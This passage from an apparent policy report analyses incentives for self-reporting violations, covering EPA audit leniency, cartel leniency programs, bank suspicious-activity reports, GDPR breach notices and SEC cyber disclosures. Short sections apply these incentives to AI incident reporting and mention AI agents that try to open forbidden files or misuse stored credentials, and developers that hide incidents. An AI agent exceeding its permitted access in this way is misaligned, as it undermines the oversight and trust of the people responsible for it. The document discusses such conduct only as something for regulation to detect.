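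By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented this as a success. To see what the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases with those the EPA had uncovered through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found through ordinary enforcement |
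|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any leniency | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings, $527,236 in court |

One disclosure by the telephone company GTE included 511 failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. A few large cases like this one make up much of the total, but the pattern holds when Pfaff and Sanchirico count only the first violation in each case. The comparison group is less reliable because it shows which violations the EPA's inspectors pursue, not how often companies commit each kind, and inspectors may ignore paperwork violations they could easily find. Missing paperwork can still matter, because a fire crew needs to know which chemicals are in a building.

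The way the fine is divided probably best explains the pattern. A company that confesses pays only the economic benefit, so confessing is worthwhile when *q* is greater than the economic benefit's share of the total fine. GTE had gained just $52,264 from its missing notices, and the EPA waived $2.38 million. The benefit was about 2% of the total, so GTE had reason to confess if it saw more than a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that has saved a lot of money by not buying pollution control equipment may owe half its fine as economic benefit, and it gains from confessing only if *q* is above 50%. The size of the total fine doesn't affect the decision, because doubling both parts leaves the economic benefit's share unchanged.

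Other explanations fit the same figures. Missing paperwork is probably easier to find than a leak, and the program excludes violations that cause serious harm, which rules out some of the worst. Companies may also have disclosed minor violations to draw the EPA's attention away from larger ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection and got inconclusive answers.

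*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that regulators moved enforcement resources away from companies that disclosed violations. Those companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny appears to have been justified. An earlier version of the paper measured performance by abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and found fewer of them at facilities that had committed to police themselves. But the study found lighter scrutiny and improvement only at facilities with clean records, which suggests that a known polluter could not avoid much scrutiny by disclosing a violation as a decoy. Even at the clean facilities, disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since managers who were already tightening their controls would have been more likely to volunteer.

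### Confessions by cartels

Antitrust agencies use leniency to catch cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. According to the Justice Department's *Fighting Cartels*, the first American program, from 1978, offered full immunity from criminal prosecution to violators who confessed before an investigation began, but officials had wide discretion over whether to grant it. Few companies applied, and the program exposed no international cartels. In 1993 the department expanded the program and made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation. By 2001, according to a department official, applications had increased more than tenfold.

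An increase in confessions doesn't prove that leniency reduces the number of cartels, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. An offer generous enough to attract every conspirator might even encourage companies to fix prices. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore examined the timing of discoveries in a complete set of US cartel charges over 20 years. Discoveries should jump at first if leniency exposes cartels more efficiently, then fall if it also deters companies from forming cartels, because fewer remain to be found. Miller's tests were consistent with both effects. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) describes the pattern as a rise in discoveries around the reform, followed by a return to the earlier level.

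If the department was finding a larger share of cartels each year but no more of them in total, fewer must have been operating. That could mean companies formed fewer cartels, or formed as many as before but the cartels ended sooner. Miller's data also cover only one country before and after one reform, so other changes in the 1990s could have contributed. A study by Brenner of 61 European cartels between 1990 and 2003 found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. The EU made an important revision to its program only in 2002, too late to affect those figures much.

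In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play rival firms in pairs. Any pair that chose to discuss prices was treated as a cartel. If both firms charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points a round, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the firm charging 7 earned 296 and the other earned 20.

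Each participant played under one of four sets of rules. The first had no antitrust law. Under the other three, a cartel had a 10% chance of detection each round and a fine of 200 points per firm, and members could report it themselves. With fines alone, a member who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing. With rewards, that member also received the partner's fine.

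| Rule | Pairs without a cartel that formed one, per round | Share of pairs in a cartel | Cartels reported by a member, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 71.6% | 96.1% | Not possible |
| Fines alone | 31.5% | 58.3% | 9.2% |
| Fines with leniency | 17.8% | 26.4% | 50.7% |
| Fines with rewards | 22.0% | 23.0% | 93.7% |

Leniency cut the share of pairs in a cartel by more than half compared with fines alone. Members who undercut their partner usually reported the cartel at the same time, before the partner could see the price, which seems to have destroyed trust. Close to 40% of cartels re-formed immediately after a conviction under fines alone, but this did not happen under leniency.

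Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price above its level with no law, because the remaining cartels charged more. Participants whose partner had cheated reported the cartel in 29% of cases, even though they lost 200 points by doing so, and the threat of this revenge seems to have deterred others from cheating. Leniency lowered average prices compared with fines alone, but not below the level with no law. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level. A fall in the number of cartels, which Miller's tests suggest, may therefore benefit customers less than it appears to. However, the participants were students who played for about 25 euros and knew the exact odds of detection, and executives who could go to prison may behave differently.

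### Lawsuits after a confession

An agency can waive its own fine, but it usually can't stop other people from suing, and many US environmental laws allow private suits against violators. The law here is unsettled, but in Pfaff and Sanchirico's reading, a company generally can't be sued over a paperwork violation it has disclosed and corrected, while a company that reports polluting a river is more exposed to claims for the damage. This may be another reason why most violations that companies disclose to the EPA involve paperwork. By 2000, 21 states had tried to reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping self-audit documents out of court, and some also granted immunity. The EPA objected to this secrecy and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that went too far.

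Lawsuits are a larger obstacle for cartels, since American customers can claim three times their losses. Let *D* be the damages that follow a confession. Even if the government waives the whole sanction *E*, a confession costs *D*, while silence costs *q*(*E* + *D*) on average. A company that minimizes cost therefore confesses only if

*E* ≥ *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

This condition is the same as the earlier one for a nondisclosure penalty, except that the waived sanction replaces *F*. If customers lost $30 million, they can claim $90 million. At a detection probability of 20%, the company confesses only if the waived sanction is at least $360 million.

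Congress tried to lower this barrier in 2004 with a law called ACPERA, which lets a company that has received leniency pay single instead of triple damages if it helps the plaintiffs. In the example, a confession would then cost $30 million, while a silent company that is caught would still owe $90 million, and the necessary sanction would fall from $360 million to $60 million. But an issue of Competition Policy International (2019) included an article on why the law was not working. Contributors also asked whether leniency would remain the main source of cartel cases, and whether it could work if future conspirators left no written record of their intentions.

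### How much leniency depends on the fear of detection

A violator who sees almost no risk of detection will confess only if the penalty is waived entirely. Even a full waiver is not enough if confessing also brings lawsuits or bad publicity. American antitrust officials reached a similar view from experience. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, a speech on leniency, Powers said every effective leniency program needs severe sanctions, "a heightened fear of detection" and predictable enforcement.

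The best field evidence on this point comes from the Audit Policy. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Immunity from prosecution for the disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. Regulators do not choose their targets at random, so some of these facilities may have had more violations to disclose. Still, we would expect this result if an inspector's visit raises a company's estimate of *q*. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a related finding from Short's work that surveillance by regulators does more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

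Companies need to trust the offer of leniency as well as fear detection, as the American cartel program shows. The 1978 and 1993 versions both offered full immunity from prosecution, but under the first, a company could confess to a crime and then learn that officials had decided to prosecute it anyway. Much of the increase in applications after 1993 probably came from removing that risk. Even a small chance of detection can be enough to make reporting worthwhile. GTE needed to see only a 2% chance, because the EPA waives the kind of penalty that made up almost all of its fine.

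When several companies share a secret, leniency can also make each one fear that another will report it. In the laboratory, the authority never had more than a 10% chance of finding a cartel, yet under leniency members reported about half of the cartels each round. Real conspirators have the same worry, since only the first to confess gets full leniency. An AI company that hides an incident usually has no partner who could confess first, so it only has to fear exposure by its own employees, its customers or an inspector.

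## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

A bank that reports a suspicious payment mostly exposes its customer, whereas a company that confesses to pollution or price-fixing exposes itself to lawsuits and bad publicity. Reporting does the bank little harm, while failing to report can bring a large fine, so banks have good reason to report too much. Banks and other financial firms in the United States filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects them.

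### What banks must report

A bank files a suspicious activity report, or SAR, to tell the government about a transaction that may involve a crime. It must file one if the transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, the customer is trying to evade another reporting rule. It normally has 30 days to file after noticing the facts that prompt the report. Casinos, stockbrokers, insurers and money transfer companies have similar duties.

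Banks must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. That rule requires no judgment, so criminals can plan around it by making several deposits of $9,500. According to the economist Előd Takáts, the authorities deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague for this reason. As a result, neither launderers nor banks can be sure what will trigger a SAR.

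In October 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank a record $1.3 billion for failures that included not filing suspicious activity reports on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Banks pay no such fines for reporting innocent customers. When prosecutors convict a launderer, regulators can check whether the bank filed a report. A needless report is harder to identify afterward, because a harmless payment may have looked odd at the time and nobody can reconstruct everything the bank knew. The law also forbids banks to reveal that a report exists, so the customer rarely finds out and has no chance to complain.

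A bank is therefore in the same position as the company with doubtful events in the arithmetic of silence. The formula for that case predicts many needless reports, but not their effect on investigators.

### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank and the government. The bank can pay to check its transfers, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether each one is money laundering, and then decides which to report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the transfer looked, and it can't afford to investigate everything. If it later uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

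Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its checks flag 1,000 transfers, including 90 of the laundering cases. Checking costs $20 per transfer and filing costs $100 per report. Laundering that the bank doesn't report has a 5% chance of being discovered anyway. The government can investigate 500 transfers and can't tell a strong report from a weak one.

| Fine per unreported case | Cheapest choice for the bank | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases found in 500 investigations |
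|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $67,000 | Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| About $67,000 to $1.8 million | Check, and report flagged transfers | 1,000 | 90 | 45 |
| Above $1.8 million | Check, and report everything | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

The lower limit is the fine at which checking becomes worthwhile. Checking all the transfers and reporting the flagged ones costs $300,000, and it protects the bank from a 5% chance of a fine on each of 90 cases, or 4.5 fines on average. The upper limit is the fine above which the bank does better to report even the 9,000 transfers that look clean. Ten of them are laundering, so leaving one unreported carries a 1 in 18,000 chance of a fine. If the fine is more than $1.8 million, the average loss from not reporting a transfer exceeds the $100 cost of a report.

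Total reports then rise tenfold while the number of laundering cases stays at 100. Investigators who used to find 45 cases now find five, as many as they would find by picking transfers at random without any reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has also spent $1.2 million on checking and filing. Real banks see degrees of suspicion, so their reports would grow more gradually.

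The most obvious remedy is a lower fine. In a 2006 draft, Takáts contrasts this with Becker's argument for maximum penalties, which applies to criminals. A bank is an informant, and fining it too heavily distorts the information it gives. Takáts also suggests a safe harbor, under which banks with a good reporting record would be exempt from fines for a period.

Takáts also concludes, more surprisingly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that cares more about laundering will search harder for unreported cases, which already puts more pressure on the bank to report. If the chance of discovery in the example doubles to 10%, both limits halve, and a $1 million fine that used to work well now makes the bank report everything. Takáts thought the United States made this mistake after September 11, 2001, when it increased both investigations and fines.

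The other remedy is a fee for each report, which the government could return to the banking industry as a whole. Each needless report makes all the others less useful, and the fee makes the bank pay for that. The fee matters most when filing is cheap. If software cuts the filing cost in the example to $1, the bank checks nothing when the fine is below $42,000 and reports every transfer when it is above that. Without a fee, no fine produces useful reports, because any fine large enough to make checking worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to report transfers that look clean. A $2 fee leads to useful reports, but only for fines between about $45,000 and $54,000.

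### Do banks really over-report?

Filings grew after penalties increased. Reports by banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, urged banks to stop "defensive filing" because it was slowing investigations, according to *BSA debate hots up*. Bank compliance officers call such filings "cover-my-ass reports", according to *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025).

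Takáts also pointed out that money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. The decline is suggestive, but the dates don't fit very well, because it began before FinCEN levied its first fines for missing SARs. Takáts had evidence that fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, but those totals include penalties on individuals, so they aren't a clean measure of the pressure on banks to report. Prosecutors may also have used SARs to bring fraud or tax charges, which his main count excludes.

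Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterward, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More pressure can therefore bring in useful information, as it does in the model when fines start low. In other Italian research cited in the 2025 paper, one analysis found that bankers were likely to file too many reports, while another suggested that some banks were withholding many high-risk reports.

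A bank can also over-report and under-report at the same time. TD Bank left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored each year, and one employee took bribes to help launder drug money. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) finds that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. These banks do risk losing profitable customers by reporting them. The number of suspicious activity reports from an area can then rise because the area has more crime, even though its banks are less careful.

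The most widely quoted estimate of how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) investigators use comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby that wants lighter rules. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 member banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This measure excludes cases where an agent read a report without contacting the bank. The banks filed only about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so they were far from reporting everything.

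Government figures usually measure how many investigations involve bank reports, instead of how many reports are used. In fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in a SAR in nearly 80% of new criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Yet only 11.7% of its investigations began with a bank report of any kind. These figures are compatible with the lobby's 4%, because a few thousand investigations can draw on SARs constantly and still leave most of several million reports unread. Nobody knows the true share, because law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

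### Reports in a searchable database

Most investigators probably start with a suspect and search for the name, whereas the model assumes that they have to choose which reports to pursue. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database in fiscal 2025. For someone who searches by name, a million irrelevant reports about other people add almost no work, and a report that looked pointless when the bank filed it may connect two suspects years later. Investigators have used this argument against raising the reporting thresholds, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020).

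In the example, investigators with a tip naming 20 suspects would be better off if the bank had reported all 10,000 transfers, because the database would then include the ten laundering cases that the bank's checks missed. The loss from over-reporting falls on investigators who read reports to find new suspects. Better software could reduce that loss too, if it can rank the reports using information the bank did not have.

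Still, most reports may never become useful. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that from 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to access only about 5.4% of the currency reports filed in those years. Those are routine cash reports. SARs are probably more useful because a person has judged each one suspicious. Searching the reports also doesn't reduce the cost to banks. The 19 banks in the lobby's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

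### Attempts to reduce needless reports

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the federal banking regulators issued guidance meant to save banks from unnecessary work. It contains four answers:

- A cash transaction close to $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the cash reporting rule.
- A bank need not conduct a separate review after filing a SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.
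- A bank need not follow FinCEN's timetable for repeat reports on continuing activity.
- A bank need not document a decision not to file.

In October 2000 FinCEN suggested reporting continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a requirement to review the customer again after each SAR. The answer about documentation may matter more for incentives. If justifying a decision not to file costs a bank $80, filing a $100 report costs only $20 more, so even a tiny risk of a fine is enough to make it file.

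The guidance did not change the law or the penalties. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programs, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The proposal resembles Takáts's first remedy, since a bank with a sound program would have less to fear from one missed report. But FinCEN still imposes large fines. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, a record for a stockbroker.

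The proposal doesn't change the SAR rules themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out, or address how much the authorities tell banks about their use of reports. A bank that doesn't know which reports helped an investigation has trouble filing better ones. The proposal also omits Takáts's reporting fee.

### Banks and AI developers compared

AI incident rules can share the features that make banks over-report: vague criteria for what to report, penalties only for failing to report, and a low cost of filing. AI may lower that cost further, since a developer could have a model read its agents' logs and draft a report on anything unusual for a few cents. In Takáts's model, reports this cheap can make it impossible to set a fine that gets a company both to look carefully and to report selectively.

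The number of events matters too. If a frontier developer has five serious incidents a year, officials can read every report, and a few doubtful ones do little harm. But a developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would produce 1,000 reports daily if one task in a thousand included a blocked attempt to open a forbidden file. Even a few companies can file many reports. In banking, the ten largest filers sent about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

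Unlike a bank, an AI developer usually reports its own failure, so a penalty large enough to prompt thousands of trivial reports may still be too small to prompt a serious one. Lowering the fine, as Takáts recommends for banks, would reduce trivial reports but weaken the already inadequate incentive to disclose serious incidents. A fee for each report would also apply to near misses like the payroll case, which the regulator would want to hear about but the company had little reason to disclose.

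Searching AI incident reports would probably also help less than searching bank reports, which contain names and account numbers that link one transaction to another. If two companies' agents misused stored passwords in the same way, one company might report a "credential exposure" and the other an "unexpected tool call", so a search for either term would miss one of the reports. Regulators could require standard fields for the model, the type of access and the outcome. Companies could also attach the agent's logs, which would give investigators much more to judge an incident by than the bare report in Takáts's model.

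## Cybersecurity breaches reported to regulators and investors

A hacked company is the victim of a crime, but reporting the crime also exposes the company's weak security, so it has more to lose than a bank that reports a suspicious customer. How much it stands to lose depends on who reads the report. In Europe, a company that loses personal data must tell a regulator, which seldom publishes the reports it receives. In the United States, a listed company must tell investors about a serious cyberattack, so lawyers who may sue the company also find out. European regulators have received many notices about trivial breaches, while some American companies have hidden serious attacks from their investors.

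### Europe's 72-hour rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers companies, hospitals, schools and most other bodies that handle personal data. A breach can be a hack, a lost laptop or an email to the wrong address. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains that an organization must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If a high risk is likely, it must also tell the people affected. Organizations that notify late or not at all can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

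A company must report a breach unless it can tell that the breach won't hurt anyone, so a company that is unsure must still report it.

Fines for late reporting have been far below the maximum. In 2018, criminals phoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and talked them into giving up their Booking.com logins, which gave the criminals access to the data of 4,109 customers. Booking.com learned of the breach on January 13, 2019 and reported it to the Dutch data protection authority on February 7, 22 days late. The authority fined the company €475,000.

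Twitter's case depended on when a company becomes "aware" of a breach. A bug in its Android app had made some users' private tweets public. Lawyers at the American parent company saw on January 3, 2019 that this might be a reportable breach. Because of a procedural mistake, the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, did not find out until January 7. It reported the breach the next day. Twitter argued that the 72-hour reporting period began on January 7, but Ireland's regulator held that the subsidiary should have known by January 3 and fined it €450,000, less than 1% of the maximum. The decision makes it harder for a company to postpone its duty to report by passing information slowly between its own offices.

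Both companies did report. Like OSHA's penalties for late injury reports, these fines might lead a company that has missed the deadline not to report. European regulators offer little leniency for reporting. Under their guidelines on fines, merely fulfilling the duty to notify does not count in a company's favor. Germany is more lenient. Its authorities may not use a breach notice in proceedings to fine the company that sent it, unless the company agrees. This protection resembles Denmark's immunity for pilots but is weaker, because the authorities can still fine the company using evidence from other sources.

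### Notices about trivial breaches

In a speech less than four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, said the regulator's breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. He said some organizations were over-reporting because they wanted to be transparent, wanted to manage what they saw as a risk to themselves, or thought they had to report everything.

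Large fines can lead companies to report breaches that they probably don't have to report. Suppose a notice costs €2,000 to prepare, an unreported breach has a 5% chance of coming out, and the fine would be €450,000, as in Twitter's case. A company that minimizes its expected costs would then report any breach with more than about a 9% chance of being legally reportable. If it expects the maximum fine of €10 million instead, the cutoff falls to 0.4%.

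The British figure probably overstates the waste, because those callers dropped their reports after a conversation. Screening a doubtful case by phone takes the regulator a few minutes. Nobody seems to publish a regular count of needless notices, so it is hard to tell whether the problem has grown. Total notices have increased. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a year earlier, though more frequent attacks could explain the increase.

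Organizations in different countries also seem to interpret the reporting threshold differently. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organizations sent about 33,000 breach notices and German ones about 28,000, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Dutch companies seem unlikely to lose data several times as often, but they have had longer to get used to reporting breaches because the Netherlands introduced its own breach law in 2016.

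### The proposal to raise the threshold

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The deadline would become 96 hours. Organizations must now report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal they would have to report a breach only if it is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* adds that there would be a common reporting template.

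Tim Hickman, a partner at White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make almost no practical difference for most companies, because a first notice can give only limited detail and the rest follows later.

The new threshold would matter more. It should remove many trivial notices, and the EU's data protection authorities support it. They told the Commission in February 2026 that the change could cut paperwork significantly without weakening protection, according to Bright Defense. These are the people who receive the notices, so their willingness to give some up is fairly good evidence that the marginal ones are of little use. (It would also save them work.)

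But the proposed wording would change what a company must do when it knows little about a breach. Today, it must report the breach because it can't show that harm is unlikely. Under the proposal, it could stay silent because it couldn't show that a high risk is likely. By investigating the breach, the company might then take on a reporting duty it would otherwise have avoided.

The proposal would also make reporting a breach more damaging to a company. At present, a company can report a medium-risk breach to the authority alone, which takes little more than the time spent on the form. Under the proposal, the same degree of risk would require both a notice to the authority and letters to customers, with some exceptions, such as for properly encrypted data. Reporting would then bring complaints and lost business, so a company would gain more by deciding that a risk was not quite high.

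The proposal is not yet law, and the 72-hour rule remains in force. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The Commission had wanted one EU-wide portal for incident reports, but the Council prefers an entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on December 7, 2026 that talks in Parliament had paused because its largest group, the EPP, was split.

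### Four business days to tell investors

In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, issued guidance telling them to disclose cyberattacks that materially damaged their business, but it set no deadline. Since December 2023, the SEC's final rule (SEC, 2023) has given companies four business days to disclose an attack once they judge it to be material. They must do so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack, and its actual or likely impact.

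An event is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days run from the company's decision that the attack is material, not from its discovery, so a company can delay the deadline by not deciding. The rule therefore also forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

At first, companies hurried to report attacks under Item 1.05, which is for material ones, without having found them to be material. Microsoft filed under the item in January 2024 after Russian hackers read some of its executives' email, but wrote that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report a few days later.

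Such filings make sense as defensive over-reporting. A company that missed the deadline risked a penalty, while one that filed too early risked only a small dip in its share price. But if companies report minor attacks under the heading for major ones, investors can't tell which are major. Investigators have the same problem in the "crying wolf" model of bank reports.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that handles company filings, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for attacks they had not judged material and to report those under another item, such as 8.01 ("other events"). Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) adds that a company that files under another item and later finds the attack material must then file under Item 1.05 within four business days. It also says that if an attack is so serious that the company knows it is material before knowing its full extent,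 the company should file under Item 1.05 at once and add the details later.

Companies followed the advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that they increasingly reported non-material attacks under Item 8.01. According to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*, 54 companies made 80 filings about cyberattacks between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05.

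The SEC reduced a form of over-reporting without changing the penalty by letting companies report doubtful events separately, under Item 8.01, without admitting that they were material. Bank regulators have no such second category, and the remedies Takáts proposed, reporting fees and lower fines, would have been harder to introduce. But Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline, so a company can appear open while continuing to describe a serious attack as not material. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, Upbound Group used it in 2026 for attacks that it judged "not material" on the facts it then had, and investors have to trust its promise to reassess.

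### Penalties for half the truth

The SEC imposed its best-known penalties in this area under older rules, for incomplete disclosure rather than silence. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and used it to enter some customers' systems. In October 2024 four of those customers agreed to pay penalties for misleading investors about the breaches.

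| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk after two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Knew of the intrusion but described it only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials |

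Avaya and Mimecast had given investors incomplete accounts of their breaches. A company that expects a fine for an incomplete account may give a full one next time, or it may decide it is safer to say as little as possible. Two of the five SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, predicting that companies would fill their filings with immaterial incidents for fear of being second-guessed.

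The SEC has since become less aggressive. On November 20, 2025, it dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds and the company's security chief, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2026). Banking associations had petitioned it in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05. In April 2026, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked it to repeal Item 106, a companion rule on how companies describe their cyber risk management. But companies were still using Item 1.05 in the summer of 2026. River Financial filed under it in June and then amended the filing three times.

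One objection to such rules is that criminals can exploit them. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the attack, although the four-day rule had not yet taken effect. A hacker's threat to talk makes a hidden breach more likely to be discovered, which should encourage companies to report. However, a company that has already missed its deadline faces the nondisclosure penalty on top of the harm from revealing the breach, so it will pay a larger ransom for silence, and a higher penalty makes the hacker's threat more valuable. Reporting on time removes most of that value, unless the hackers can also publish what they stole.

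### Attacks that companies hid

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, tried to identify attacks that companies had hidden from investors before the four-day rule. They combined two databases and checked the dates against news reports and company filings, which gave them 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. The outsider was often a customer whose card number had been stolen, or the hacker. They also compared each company's share price with the market.

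| Group | Attacks | Average change in share price over the next 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered by outsiders | 47 | −3.56% |
| Discovered by outsiders, but immaterial according to the company | 86 | +0.95% |

Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. A severity index based on the type and number of stolen records also supports this conclusion, but less clearly. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for disclosed ones.

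They also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. Their reasoning extends the version of the apple example in which only some sellers have counted. Investors know that a silent company may be hiding an attack, so they should already pay a little less for its shares. The discount equals the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average loss from one. A manager who cares about the share price reveals an attack only if the news would lower the price by less than this discount.

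Disclosed attacks cost firms 0.72% of their market value on average. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers will disclose, that cutoff is twice the average, or 1.44%. Hidden attacks cost 3.56% on average, so investors' discount for a possible hidden attack reaches 1.44% when they put its probability at 1.44/3.56, or about 40%. Managers keep quiet when investors' suspicion is below that level.

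The 40% is a rough figure. It could be as low as 20% without the assumption of evenly spread losses, and it rises to 69% if companies' own damage estimates replace share prices. The calculation is also weak because the 0.72% fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices can also reflect lost trust as well as damage, since investors may sell when they learn that managers hid an attack.

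The finding that companies hide their worst attacks may also reflect which hidden attacks are discovered. Severe attacks are more likely to come out, since thousands of stolen cards attract attention, so the data probably omit mild attacks that companies hid successfully. The result also depends on keeping the 86 "immaterial" attacks separate from the 47 withheld ones. Companies had no duty to disclose immaterial attacks, but they applied that label themselves after outsiders had found the attacks. If the two groups are combined, the average fall is 0.64%, about the same as for attacks that companies disclosed. The study shows that some companies hid serious attacks, but it is less convincing on whether hidden attacks are generally worse.

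The study's evidence is consistent with companies disclosing attacks more often when discovery is more likely. On average, 14 financial analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks and 10 followed those that withheld them, and more scrutiny presumably raises the chance of discovery. Share prices did not fall further when a company waited at least two weeks and then disclosed the attack itself, but they fell by 4.83% when outsiders exposed an attack the company had known about for more than two weeks.

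A clear legal duty may also have reduced withholding. Companies incorporated in states that require notice to the state's attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks (only six of 51), compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. But state breach laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so many companies in the comparison group probably had the same duty.

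Managers may also have personal reasons to stay silent. On Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same economists summarized a related study of 192 attacks. When companies withheld an attack, their top officers sold shares after it happened and before investors found out. The study found no significant selling before voluntary disclosures. An officer who has sold shares has a strong reason to keep the attack secret, because disclosure would expose the sale as insider trading.

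### The Uber case and personal liability

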